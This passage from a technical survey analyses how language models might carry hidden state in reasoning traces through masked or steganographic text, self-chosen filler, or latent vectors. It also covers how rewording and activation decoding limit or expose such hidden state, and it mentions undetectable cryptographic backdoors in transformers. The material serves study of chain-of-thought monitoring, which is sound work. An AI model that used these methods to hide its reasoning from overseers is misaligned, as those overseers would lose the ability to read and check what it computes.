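Domunco and colleagues state that a transformer needs at least as many layers as the circuit, however it uses attention and tokens, because neither attention nor a feed-forward network can evaluate more than one circuit layer at a time. This is true of a transformer that imitates the compiled circuit layer by layer, but not necessarily of every transformer that computes Keccak, because a different circuit may compute the same function with fewer layers. The researchers say that the constants in their formulas come from the compiler and that another compiler might do better.

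A circuit with 50 layers shows how much better. It is not in their paper, but it uses the same kind of gate and is no wider:

1. For each bit, the first layer of a round has the same 11 gates as before. They test whether at least one of the 11 bits is 1, whether at least two are, and so on.
2. Alternately adding and subtracting the outputs of these gates gives exactly 1 if the number of 1s is odd, and 0 if it is even. Threshold gates add up weighted inputs anyway, so the gates in the next layer can do this calculation themselves. The second layer of θ is then unnecessary.
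3. The operations χ and ι compute each new bit from three of these results, *a*, *b* and *c*. The sum *a* + 2*b* + 4*c* is between 0 and 7 and is different for each combination. Seven gates compare it with the numbers 1 to 7.
4. Some weighted sum of these seven outputs, plus a constant, equals the new bit. The first layer of the next round can calculate this sum directly too.

A round now takes two layers instead of six, so 24 rounds take 48, or 50 with the input and output layers. By depth alone, this circuit would fit into an 80-layer model. Two layers of gates can even compute any function of 1,600 bits, if the first layer has a gate for every input on which the answer is 1. That would take an absurd number of gates, but it shows that a minimum depth for a particular hash function is meaningful only with a limit on width.

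In the compiled version, each additional block of input adds 146 layers, because Keccak processes the blocks one after another. If a mask depended on the whole question in this way, no fixed number of layers would be enough for questions of every length. A Merkle tree, which hashes blocks separately and combines the results in pairs, is shallower. With a one-round toy version of Keccak, Domunco and colleagues' formulas give 74 layers for a chain of eight blocks and 35 for a tree. The depth of the tree still grows with the logarithm of the number of blocks, whereas Naor and Reingold's functions have constant depth at any input length.

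If the model runs out of layers before it has computed the mask, it cannot recover the state in that pass, so the next step cannot use the state even though it is still in the trace. Even when the model has enough layers to compute the mask, fewer remain for the next step, because anything that depends on the state has to wait until the model has decoded it. In an 80-layer model, a mask that took 50 layers would leave about 30 for the next step of the problem.

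### Why training would struggle to find the key

In the constructions so far, a theorist puts the key in the weights. Learning the key from examples would be very hard. An efficient method that learned to predict a pseudorandom function's outputs better than chance would also distinguish the function from a random one, which by definition no efficient method can do. This rules out learning the function by gradient descent, and more data would not help. For Qian's function, a number of examples proportional to *N* is enough to determine the key, but the only way Qian gives to find it is exhaustive search.

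Qian also proves a version of this for neural networks. A small network with two hidden layers can compute the function, with its outputs scaled between 0 and 1. Always guessing one half gives an average squared error of about 1/12. If the lattice problems are hard, no efficient learner can reliably get the error down to 1/100 for every key, even with a quantum computer and a free choice of model.

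Like most of cryptography, these results concern keys that grow without limit, and small instances can be learnable. *TAPAS* (2025), which provides data for AI attacks on learning with errors, describes models that recover secrets from millions of examples. In some settings these models match or outperform conventional attacks, although decades of study have found no notable weakness in the problem itself.

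A function isn't necessarily hard to learn just because its output looks random. Li and Zeng (2025), in *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*, trained a 12-layer transformer on the output of the Mersenne Twister, a common random number generator that was not designed to resist attack. The model reached almost perfect accuracy on its training data, but each run used at most 4,096 items, so the model may have memorized the numbers without learning how to generate them.

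The hardness results apply to a model that has to learn somebody else's key from coded examples. But a model that develops a code during reinforcement learning could use any key, as long as it used the same one for writing and reading. Domunco and colleagues consider it an open question whether gradient descent can find circuits like theirs. Rewarding correct answers would not by itself favour such circuits, because a simple code, or none at all, works equally well and leaves more layers for the problem.

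Somebody with access to the weights could also install a keyed function by hand. Domunco and colleagues cite Draguns and others, who built cryptographic circuits into transformers as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret input triggers. No polynomial-time method that relies on the model's activations can detect these backdoors. A masked trace is more exposed because the model has to undo the mask in every pass, not only when it receives a secret input, and a reader with the weights can run the same pass.

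## State carried in ordinary-looking text

A masked trace looks like random tokens, so anyone who reads it can tell that it contains a code. In a trace that has to pass for ordinary prose, each token must be one that a normal text might contain at that point, and only the choice among such tokens can carry state. Ordinary-looking text therefore holds fewer bits per token than a masked trace, and the same computation may need a longer trace.

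### How much room ordinary text leaves

Entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is. If token *v* has probability *p*(*v*) given the text so far, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\,\log_2 p(v)$$

Two equally likely continuations give an entropy of one bit. Three continuations with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 give 1.5 bits. If only one continuation is possible, the entropy is zero and the token cannot carry any state.

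If each token of ordinary text has about *h* bits of entropy, there are about $2^{hN}$ plausible texts of *N* tokens, so choosing one of them conveys at most about *hN* bits. Steganography is the study of messages concealed in innocent-looking material. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, prove that a writer can reach this limit if the symbols of ordinary text are independent of each other and nobody alters the text in transit. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) extends the result to texts in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones.

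English leaves little room by this measure. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) estimated the entropy of English with four language models of one to eight billion parameters. On web text, uncertainty about the next character kept falling as the models saw more of a document, up to about 10,000 characters, partly because a growing share of tokens became almost certain. They consider one explanation in which a property of the whole document, such as its topic, may shape all the word choices. If so, the entropy left once a reader knows this property would be less than half a bit per character.

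One of the models averages 4.79 characters per token, so half a bit per character is about 2.4 bits per token. Its vocabulary has 100,278 tokens, so a token that did not have to look ordinary could carry up to 16.6 bits.

The room for carrying state also varies with how predictable the text is. Scheibner and colleagues found poems much less predictable than web pages or encyclopedia articles. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that only a minority of tokens in language models' reasoning traces have high entropy. These tend to occur where one part of the reasoning leads to the next, while tokens that complete a word or phrase are nearly fixed by the text before them.

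### What it means for text to be undetectable

The information-theoretic definition of undetectability, which Cachin proposed in 1998 and *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates, compares two probability distributions. Let *C*(*x*) be the probability of a text *x* in ordinary writing and *S*(*x*) its probability in writing that carries a hidden message. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

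$$D(C\,\|\,S) = \sum_x C(x)\,\log_2\frac{C(x)}{S(x)}$$

A system is ε-secure if this number is below ε. If the number is zero, the two distributions are identical, so no test can tell them apart, however long it runs.

The divergence is the average number of bits of evidence that an ordinary text gives against the hypothesis that it carries a message. This evidence adds up across independent texts, so at 0.01 bits per text, 1,000 texts give ten bits, which changes the odds by a factor of about 1,000. Cachin also gives a looser definition, which only requires the divergence per symbol to approach zero as the text gets longer. Wang and Moulin criticize it because the total divergence can still grow without limit, and a reader would then almost always detect the message.

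In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002) limit the reader's computing time instead. They call a system secure if a polynomial-time reader who can sample ordinary text cannot recognize the altered text noticeably better than by guessing. They prove that such systems exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

Their general result also requires every block of text to have a probability below 1/2, given the text before it. Many single tokens are far more predictable than that, so a block would have to span several tokens. Their constructions carry at most one hidden bit per block.

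The computational definition suits the theory of traces better than Cachin's does. In the theorems, the question and the weights determine the whole trace, so the word choices are not truly random. A pseudorandom function can still make them look random to an efficient reader.

Many readers apply a looser standard than either definition. A person skimming a trace might accept sentences that a statistical test would reject, so a model whose text only has to look ordinary to that person can carry more bits per token than the entropy of ordinary text.

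### Seven tokens for each rearrangement

In the S5 problem, the current order of the five objects takes seven bits. If each token has room for one extra bit, the model needs seven tokens to record an order, so 1,000 rearrangements take 7,000 tokens instead of 1,000. Other amounts of room give these lengths:

| Spare bits per token | Tokens per order | Tokens for 1,000 rearrangements | Rearrangements within 100,000 tokens |
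|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 4,000 | 25,000 |
| 1 | 7 | 7,000 | 14,285 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 14,000 | 7,142 |
| 0.1 | 70 | 70,000 | 1,428 |

The overhead depends on how much state each token of the legible trace carries. In the gate-by-gate construction, each token is a single bit, so an ordinary-looking trace with one spare bit per token need not be longer than the legible one.

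Skipping steps also saves tokens. A model that combines 20 rearrangements in one pass writes only 50 orders for 1,000 rearrangements. At seven tokens each, those orders take 350 tokens, fewer than a legible trace that records every step would need.

These counts assume that a single forward pass can decode the last order, work out the next one and choose a word that fits the text. In experiments, language models have mostly failed to compute and hide the computation at the same time, with partial success only on very simple tasks. The 2026 paper *NEST* found this across 34 models.

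### When the overhead grows with the question

Suppose the ordinary-looking version of a trace uses *k*(*n*) tokens for each token of the legible one, where *n* is the length of the question. A constant *k* leaves the model's expressive power intact, as with any code. If *k* grows polynomially, traces of polynomial length still cover everything in P. For example, if *k*(*n*) = *n*, a legible trace of *n*² tokens becomes one of *n*³ tokens. But a real model has a limited context window, so even a constant *k* of 7 cuts the number of steps that fit to a seventh.

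One reason the overhead can grow is that the state may get larger. For example, an algorithm that searches a network of *V* points has to use a label for each point it refers to, and each label takes about log₂ *V* bits.

Another possible reason is that long texts become more predictable. Hilberg conjectured that the entropy per character falls like 1/√*N* after *N* characters. The total entropy of a text would then grow only like √*N*, so carrying twice as many bits would take four times as much text. Scheibner and colleagues found that the entropy per character of web text showed no sign of levelling off, which is consistent with it eventually falling to zero, but it fell much more slowly than data from shorter texts would suggest. The entropy per character of poems seemed to level off, which would leave room for a constant number of bits per character.

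According to *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a writer can hide bits with perfect security only if they know the distribution of ordinary material. Anyone else who sends *n* items must keep the total number of hidden bits proportional to √*n* to avoid almost certain detection. If the same law held for tokens, with a constant of one, hiding the 7,000 bits of the S5 example would take 49 million tokens.

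According to *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013), this square root law is not universal, since some models of the problem allow a number of hidden bits proportional to *n*. A language model has the exact distribution of ordinary text if "ordinary" means what the same model would otherwise have written, but only an approximation if it means human writing.

Results about P still hold even if the trace becomes quadratically longer, but results about linear traces need rechecking. For the S5 problem, the outcome depends on the overhead. If it grows like log *n*, a linear trace can hold about *n*/log *n* orders, which is still enough in theory because a TC0 circuit can compose about log *n* rearrangements at once. If *n* tokens can hold only about √*n* bits, the model would have to compose about √*n* rearrangements between one recorded order and the next. The method then fails unless TC0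 equals NC1, because no TC0 circuit could otherwise do this at every length.

### How short a trace can be

A model can make up for the overhead by skipping steps only if a shorter trace is possible. *Reasoning about Reasoning* notes that few lower bounds on trace length exist. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves several without assuming anything about TC0. Its results are for transformers in which each attention head retrieves information from only the highest-scoring position.

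The proof uses random restrictions, a technique from circuit complexity that fixes some input bits so that the rest of the computation becomes simple:

1. Fix a fraction of the question's bits so that they capture the attention of the heads. With the right choice, every vector the model computes over the question depends on at most *c* of the bits that remain free. The number *c* does not depend on the question's length *N*.
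2. Now fix more bits to determine the trace, one token at a time. Each head retrieves one vector, so fixing at most *c* bits is enough to settle what it retrieves. With *H* heads in each of *L* layers, a token uses up at most *cHL* bits.
3. After *M* tokens, this has used up at most *cHLM* bits. If *M* grows more slowly than *N*, most of the question is still free, yet the whole trace and the answer are already determined.

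For some problems this is no obstacle. A single 0 determines the AND of *N* bits, and one attention head can find it without a trace. Parity, the question of whether the number of 1s is even or odd, stays undetermined until the last bit is fixed. A trace for parity therefore needs a number of tokens proportional to *N*. The same approach gives bounds for other problems:

| Problem | Minimum trace length, up to a constant factor | Length that is enough |
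|---|---|---|
| Parity of *N* bits | *N* | *N* |
| Middle bit of the product of two *N*-bit numbers | *N* | *N* log *N*, for the whole product |
| Median of *N* numbers | *N* | *N* |
| Finding out whether a route exists in a network with *E* one-way links and *V* points | *E* log *V* | *E* log *V* |

A hard-attention transformer needs no trace to recognize a regular language in AC0, but it needs a trace of at least linear length for any other regular language. The S5 problem is outside AC0, so it needs a linear trace. These bounds apply to encoded traces as well as legible ones, because the proof does not depend on what the tokens mean and holds even if the vocabulary grows with the question. In this setting, skipping steps shortens a trace for S5 by at most a constant factor, so it cannot offset an overhead that keeps growing.

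The bounds do not establish how many tokens a real model needs. For questions written in bits, the formula in the proof replaces *c* with at least *c*(2^*c* + 1) at each layer. Starting from 1, that gives 3, then 27, and then about 3.6 billion after three layers, so the guaranteed minimum is tiny for any practical question.

Hard attention is also a restrictive assumption, since hard-attention heads cannot average over many positions. Log-precision transformers can in theory solve parity, multiplication and the median with no trace. Amiri and colleagues reply that trained transformers struggle with these problems on long inputs, because changing almost any part of the input can change the answer. They leave open whether a more realistic model of transformers allows much shorter traces that transformers can still learn.

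Larger minimums, such as *N*², would be much harder to prove. A Turing machine's steps translate into trace tokens, so a lower bound on the trace's length would also be a lower bound on the machine's running time. Amiri and colleagues note that such bounds have been extremely difficult to prove even for NP-complete problems.

Their experiments, which used ordinary softmax attention, give a rough idea of how many steps a trained model can skip. They trained transformers on parity for up to 500 bits, using traces with only every *k*th running result. The models succeeded up to a *k* of about three. On the median task, some runs failed even when the trace left out only every other step. Savings of this size could offset an overhead of two or three tokens per step, but not seven.

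### Rewording the trace between steps

A model can use a hidden state only if it reads back the text that carried it. Suppose a program rewords the trace while the model is still working. Wang and Moulin show that the capacity is then the mutual information between the original text and the altered one, which is the number of bits about the original that a reader can still recover. In their simplest example, each symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the program flips a fraction δ of them at random. The capacity per symbol is

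$$1 + \delta\log_2\delta + (1-\delta)\log_2(1-\delta)$$

Flipping 11% of the symbols halves the capacity, so the S5 example would need at least 14 tokens per order instead of seven. Flipping half of them reduces it to zero. Light rewording therefore lengthens a hidden computation but doesn't necessarily stop it.

Hopper and colleagues point out that an unrestricted program could destroy any hidden information by replacing each message with a fresh sample of ordinary text. If nothing that depends on the hidden state survives, and a TC0 circuit could have written the visible text from the question, the model can solve only what it could solve by answering immediately. He and colleagues prove a quantitative version of this. Replacing the trace with text that does not depend on its content, such as a restatement of the question, limits the accuracy of any transformer, however it was trained,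 and on the most serial tasks the limit is chance.

Rewording a finished trace has no effect on the computation, because the model has already used the original. If the program instead erases the hidden state after every *m* tokens, the model has to start again from the question each time, so it gains no more than a trace of *m* tokens would give it. At seven tokens per order, rewording every 700 tokens would limit a model that records every step to 100 rearrangements. For the erasure to work, the model also has to process the reworded text from the beginning, because language models usually store the vectors they computed for earlier tokens, and those vectors could preserve the state even after the words have changed.

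Rewording a text without changing its meaning preserves any state that the meaning carries. If a trace openly lists the order of the five objects after each rearrangement, a paraphrase of it is just as useful. Such rewording also preserves hidden state that depends on what the text is about rather than how it is phrased, so a program that only swaps synonyms may leave enough of that state for the computation to continue.

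## Filler tokens that carry no state

Filler is text that is the same for every question, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 100. A transformer that writes filler instead of a trace doesn't get the added expressive power proved for readable traces. It can still get a smaller benefit, because every extra token gives it another position to compute in.

### Why 1,000 dots are not 1,000 steps

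Suppose a model working on the S5 word problem writes 1,000 dots instead of 1,000 partial products. The dots do not depend on the rearrangements, so they could have been part of the question. The model's answer is therefore the result of a single forward pass over a longer text.

This is true even if the model writes the dots one at a time and computes something useful at each one. The vector for the 400th dot might contain the product of several rearrangements in layer 10. The model can retrieve that product at later dots through attention, but only from layer 11 onward, so only the remaining layers can build on it. Only the written token returns to the bottom layer, and it is always a dot. A chain of dependent calculations therefore cannot be longer than the number of layers.

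In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) argue that a transformer with any polynomial number of filler tokens stays within TC0. If a constant-depth circuit with about *n*³ gates can simulate a transformer on *n* tokens, adding *n*² dots raises the size to about *n*⁶ gates, which is still polynomial, and leaves the depth unchanged.

The limit depends on the architecture. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) proves that hybrid models, which combine attention with recurrent layers, can solve every problem in NC1 if polynomially many blank tokens follow the question. A recurrent layer passes information from each position to the next within the same layer, so it can carry state across the blank tokens without that state appearing in the text.

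### More room for parallel work

Pfau and colleagues use the 3SUM problem to illustrate what filler can add. In its simplest form, the input is a list of digits, and the model must decide whether any three add up to a multiple of 10. A list of 12 digits contains 66 pairs. With one dot per pair, the model can add the two digits at each dot in one layer and check for a matching third digit in the next. It then checks at the answer position whether there was a match at any dot. A longer list requires more dots but no more layers.

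London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, show that transformers can evaluate any constant-depth circuit in this way. Pause tokens are another name for filler. Their construction has one pause token for each gate and one for each wire, and the position encodings describe how these are connected. Two transformer layers evaluate one level of the circuit:

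1. In the first layer, each wire's token copies the value of the input or gate where the wire starts.
2. In the second layer, each gate's token combines the values of its wires, and a feed-forward network computes the gate's output.

The construction resembles the one by Li and colleagues that writes a token for each gate, but here the gates' values exist only in the vectors. Each level of the circuit therefore takes two layers, so the circuit's depth must be constant.

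London and Kanade prove that transformers with constant precision, logarithmic width and polynomially many pause tokens can solve exactly the problems in AC0. Without pause tokens, these transformers can solve only some of those problems, because circuits of one fixed polynomial size can simulate all of the transformers but cannot compute every function in AC0. Wide transformers have an advantage over narrow ones for the same reason.

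This proof allows a different transformer for each input length. If a computable rule has to generate all these transformers, London and Kanade prove a gain only for a fixed number of layers and a quasipolynomial number of pause tokens. They also prove that pause tokens cannot fully replace depth. For any number of layers, some deeper transformer can solve a problem that transformers with that many layers cannot solve even with polynomially many pause tokens.

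At logarithmic precision, transformers with polynomially many pause tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. London and Kanade could not prove that the pause tokens are necessary, which they attribute to the lack of strong lower bounds for TC0 circuits. But if each input length can have its own transformer, a counting argument appears to be enough. For large *n*, a circuit with *n*³ gates can simulate any such transformer that has no pause tokens. There are 2^(*n*⁴) functions that depend only on the first 4 log₂ *n* bits of the input, far more than there are circuits with *n*³ gates. Constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can compute all of these functions by listing the *n*⁴ possible values of those bits, so some of the functions are in AC0 but cannot be computed without pause tokens. The argument does not apply to transformers that a computable rule generates.

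### Blanks for the variables of a formula

Merrill and Sabharwal use logical formulas instead of circuits to prove that blanks let a single transformer solve everything in uniform TC0. For example, 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether a list of digits has positions *i*, *j* and *k* whose digits add up to a multiple of 10. The formula for this problem has three variables, so a list of *n* digits gets *n*³ blanks, one for each choice of the three positions.

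Each blank records whether a part of the formula is true for its own choice of positions, and the layers evaluate the formula from the innermost part outwards. To check the choices of *k* for given *i* and *j*, a blank attends to all the blanks with the same *i* and *j* and averages their values. An average above zero means that at least one *k* works, and an average of one means that they all do. The model can also check whether most choices work, and formulas that can use "there is", "for all" and "for most" define exactly the problems in uniform TC0.

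The number of blanks this construction needs grows quickly, reaching a billion for a formula with three variables and a question of 1,000 tokens. Svete and colleagues found that the general result holds for different types of attention, as long as each position has enough memory to store the address of another.

Blanks make the computation wider, but going beyond TC0 also requires more depth. Merrill and Sabharwal add depth by running the same block of layers repeatedly (looping), with more repetitions for longer questions. The table compares the results for log-precision transformers with saturated attention. TC1 is defined like TC0 but allows depth proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the input length, and NC allows depth proportional to any fixed power of log *n*.

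| Tokens before the answer | Layers | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fixed | Nothing outside TC0 |
| Polynomially many blanks | Fixed | Exactly TC0 |
| Polynomially many blanks | A block repeated about log *n* times | Exactly TC1 |
| Polynomially many blanks | A block repeated about (log *n*)^*d* times, for any fixed *d* | Exactly NC |
| Polynomially many tokens that carry state | Fixed | Exactly P |

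TC1 includes the S5 problem, which needs no blanks at that depth. It also includes deciding whether a route connects two points in a network, for which the known construction uses about *n*³ blanks. Most researchers believe that NC is smaller than P and that evaluating a given circuit is outside NC. If so, a trace that carries state is still more powerful than blanks and looping together. Looping also increases the opaque serial depth, because the extra steps happen between written tokens.

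### Teaching small models to use dots

Pfau and colleagues tested whether transformers can learn to use filler. They trained four-layer models with 34 million parameters from scratch on 10 million examples of a harder version of 3SUM. In this version, each item is a tuple of digits, and the sum must be zero modulo 10 in every place. With 12 items of three digits each, models with filler reached 100% accuracy. Models that answered immediately reached 66%, close to guessing, even though they trained for five times as many epochs.

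In a second task, the model had to count the pairs that add up to zero, but a random shift disguised every digit. Only the last token of the question revealed which of ten shifts applied, so the model could not start counting while reading the list. The filler was mainly a repeat of the disguised list. The best of five runs reached 93.6% with filler, 78.7% with an immediate answer and 95.1% with a written trace. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 63%.

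Success depended on the kind of training data. The models that learned 3SUM saw filler in half of their examples and, in the other half, traces that listed the sum of every pair. These traces taught a method that the model could also carry out across the dots, with each dot handling its own pair. Two other kinds of training data did not work:

- **Filler only.** Accuracy on lists of 14 items stayed at about 71%, no better than answering immediately.
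- **Filler and sequential reasoning.** Half of the examples contained traces in which later steps depended on earlier results, as they usually do when people reason. In eight of nine runs, models did not learn to use the dots.

London and Kanade also needed special training data to teach two-layer transformers to compute the parity of a string of bits. No model did better than chance when trained only on the final answers, so London and Kanade added hints by training the model to predict at the *j*th pause token whether the string contains at least *j* 1s. These values are enough to work out the parity, as in the shallower Keccak circuit. Models with one pause token per bit did better than models without pause tokens, whose accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits.

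Without pause tokens, the task is difficult partly because masking lets only the last position see the whole string. Removing the mask kept accuracy nearly perfect up to about 200 bits, though pause tokens did better still. The comparison with ordinary masked models is imperfect because those models received different hints: the parity of the string up to each bit.

Pause tokens can change what a model learns during training as well as how much it can compute when it answers, so an improvement after training with them may not come from extra computation. In *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) inserted pause tokens during fine-tuning without training the model to predict them. In a synthetic task, this overwrote about a quarter as much of the model's earlier learning as fine-tuning without them, with the same final performance on the new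 material.

### Large language models with filler

When Pfau and colleagues wrote in 2024, filler had not helped commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 on common question-answering and mathematics tests. More recent models benefit from it without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about one trillion). Each prompt contained five worked examples, which also included filler, and an instruction to answer without reasoning in words.

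| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two-fact addition | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Two-hop letter position | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

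For two-fact addition, the filler was 50 dots for DeepSeek V3 and a count to 50 for Kimi K2. Kimi K2 also got an easier version of the equations. DeepSeek's three-point gain on two-fact addition is the net result of larger changes in both directions. With counting filler, 135 of 1,500 answers went from wrong to right, so many others must have gone from right to wrong.

Dots, numbers and letters in their usual order worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences gave smaller gains. Filler placed before the question did not help, as expected if the model uses filler to work on the question.

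Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models using a count from 1 to 100 as filler. With the filler, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 71.8% to 81.8% at multiplying four-digit numbers and from 45.8% to 57.0% at nested arithmetic. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B gained nothing on either task. The largest reported gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is unreliable because the model wrote out its reasoning in roughly 90% of cases. The researchers discarded those answers, which may have left mostly easier questions.

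Baherwani and colleagues also show that filler can help without any hidden work on the question. In one test without worked examples, adding counting filler raised Qwen3-235B's multiplication accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. Accuracy was still 60.7% when they blocked the filler positions from attending to any earlier text. Those positions could not access the numbers, so they could not have helped multiply them. The researchers suggest that the filler may instead have changed how the model distributed its attention.

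### What the activations contained

Brauer and colleagues found stronger evidence of hidden computation in their two models. They applied the logit lens, which Fang and Marks used on encoded reasoning, at every layer and filler position. In two-fact addition, the first number was clearest at the earliest filler positions and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing, so the model had found the facts but failed to add them.

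The researchers tested whether the answer depended on these vectors by taking the stored attention keys and values for the filler positions in one question and inserting them into another. The two questions involved different facts but required adding the same number to them. With 100 dots, the answer to the question that supplied the keys and values rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the next token, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

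They also built a decoder that does not need the correct intermediate values. It adds up each token's logit-lens scores across layers and positions, after subtracting the average over all examples to remove tokens that always score high. It then gives the 50 highest-scoring tokens to another language model, which guesses what the first model was computing. Across tasks and models, the best guessing model identified the right values in 82% to 94% of the examples that the first model had answered correctly.

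The guesser relied partly on context, such as the names of elements. In two-fact addition on DeepSeek V3, removing all tokens except numbers reduced its success rate from 82% to 36%. On the system of equations, which had no such context, the correct value was among the two highest-scoring numbers in 82% of cases even without a guesser. All the tasks had intermediate values that a single word or number could express, so these rates may not hold for vaguer kinds of reasoning.

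### Parallel work on shallow tasks

These gains do not contradict the theorem, which only rules out chains of steps that grow with the length of the question. Every task here can be solved in a single forward pass. Two-fact addition takes two parallel lookups and one sum. The example with equations takes four operations in a row: doubling 51, subtracting 21, tripling the result and subtracting 79. DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers, and it solved nearly a third of these problems even without filler.

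The activations also fit this explanation. Without filler, the intermediate values of the equations appeared at the answer position, with earlier steps in lower layers and later steps in higher ones. With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The dots therefore seem to have given DeepSeek more places to do the same short computation, which could make the result more reliable without allowing a longer chain of steps.

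A model could still do useful parallel work across a row of dots, such as looking up many facts or comparing many pairs of items, and the text would show none of it. But if TC0 differs from NC1, the dots could not replace written partial products as S5 problems grow longer.

### Filler that the model chooses itself

The argument for the TC0 limit assumes that the filler is fixed in advance. If the number of dots instead depends on the model's calculations, it can carry state. A single row of up to *n*² dots still does not escape the limit, because its length can carry only about 2 log₂ *n* bits, and a trace with so few bits adds no power beyond TC0.

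Filler tokens can carry state if the model repeatedly chooses how many to write. Suppose it numbers the 120 orders of five objects and, after each rearrangement, writes the current order's number as a row of dots followed by a line break. A model could use this trace to solve the S5 problem at any length. For 1,000 rearrangements, the trace would average about 61,500 tokens if all orders were equally common. With two kinds of dots, seven tokens per order would be enough. Such a trace looks like filler but encodes the current order, and it keeps the full expressive power of a readable trace.

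*Catch Your Breath* (2025) describes models that could in principle do something similar. They can output a "don't know" signal instead of the next word. This inserts a pause token and gives the model another step. The number of pauses between words depends on the model's calculations, and later passes can count the pauses.

However, filler that a model writes itself does not necessarily carry state. Brauer and colleagues showed Kimi K2.5, a later version trained to reason, examples of the filler format and then let it write its own. It followed the format in 71% of attempts. When it did, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% without filler to 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with a count to 25. Because the prompt determined the kind and number of tokens, the model could not encode state in them.

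Replacing a model's own filler with a standard sequence can show whether its choice of filler affects its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.0% on multiplication when it wrote a series of pause words itself and 80.7% when Baherwani and colleagues supplied them, a difference within the margin of error. If the model had stored state in its choice of filler, the replacement should have lowered its accuracy more.

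The same researchers used reinforcement learning to test whether Qwen3-235B would learn to use filler better. The model could choose among 17 types, such as animal names or digits of pi, and sometimes invented its own. On multiplication, it settled on colours, fruits and the words of the NATO alphabet after about 30 training steps, but the filler gave it no lasting advantage. Even if the choice among 17 types had depended on the question, it would have carried only about four bits per answer, too few to take the model beyond TC0.

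## Vectors and new symbols in place of words

Dots carry no state in an ordinary transformer because only the written token returns to the bottom layer. Some newer designs return the vector from the top of the model, either alongside the token or in place of it. Others let the model write symbols that had no meaning before training. Both kinds of trace can carry state that the next forward pass can decode, so the model keeps the expressive power of a readable trace even though these traces were never language. With vectors, it can also solve some problems in far fewer steps.

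### What returns to the bottom layer

An ordinary model uses its final vector to choose a token and starts the next pass from that token's embedding. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which skips the token and uses each final vector as the next input. A special marker switches the model into this mode, and another switches it back to writing words.

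In theory, such a model can do anything an ordinary one can in the same number of steps. A few extra layers can find the highest-scoring token and output its embedding, so the next pass receives the same input as if the model had written that token.

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers repeatedly. It can imitate any deterministic chain of thought with one loop per token, according to earlier work that Xu and Sato (2026) cite in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*.

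The full-bandwidth transformer keeps the words and adds the vector. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*. After each token, the next input is

$$W^H h_{t-1} \odot \sigma(W^G e_t)$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding of the new token and $h_{t-1}$ is the top-layer vector that produced it. $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned matrices, the function σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The token therefore controls how much of each entry of the vector gets through.

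If a single set of weights handles all input lengths, none of these designs can solve problems outside P in a polynomial number of steps, because an ordinary computer can simulate each pass in polynomial time, whether it passes on a token or a vector. Wang and colleagues also point out that their feedback does not lengthen the longest possible computation. With *L* layers and *T* tokens, that length is proportional to *LT* with or without the feedback. But in an ordinary model this computation has to pass through the written tokens, while with feedback it can continue in the vectors. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure in which these vectors do not count as interpretable points.

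### How much a vector can hold

A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries 17 bits. A vector with 4,000 entries of 16 bits each holds up to 64,000 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. One vector could in principle hold about 9,000 of the seven-bit orders in the S5 problem.

In asymptotic theory, the advantage is smaller if the model's width is fixed. At logarithmic precision, a fixed-width vector holds a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the question. The largest theoretical gains come when the width also grows with *n*.

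Wang and colleagues tested whether real models benefit from the extra capacity by training models with about one billion parameters, vectors of 1,536 entries and a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens. The table gives percentage scores after instruction tuning. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, MATH-500 competition problems, and the other two tests cover programming.

| Test | Standard model, 400 billion tokens | Full-bandwidth model, 400 billion tokens | Standard model, one trillion tokens |
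|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4 | 70.7 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 | 46.4 | 49.0 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval | 44.9 | 46.4 | 50.0 |
| MBPP | 40.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 |

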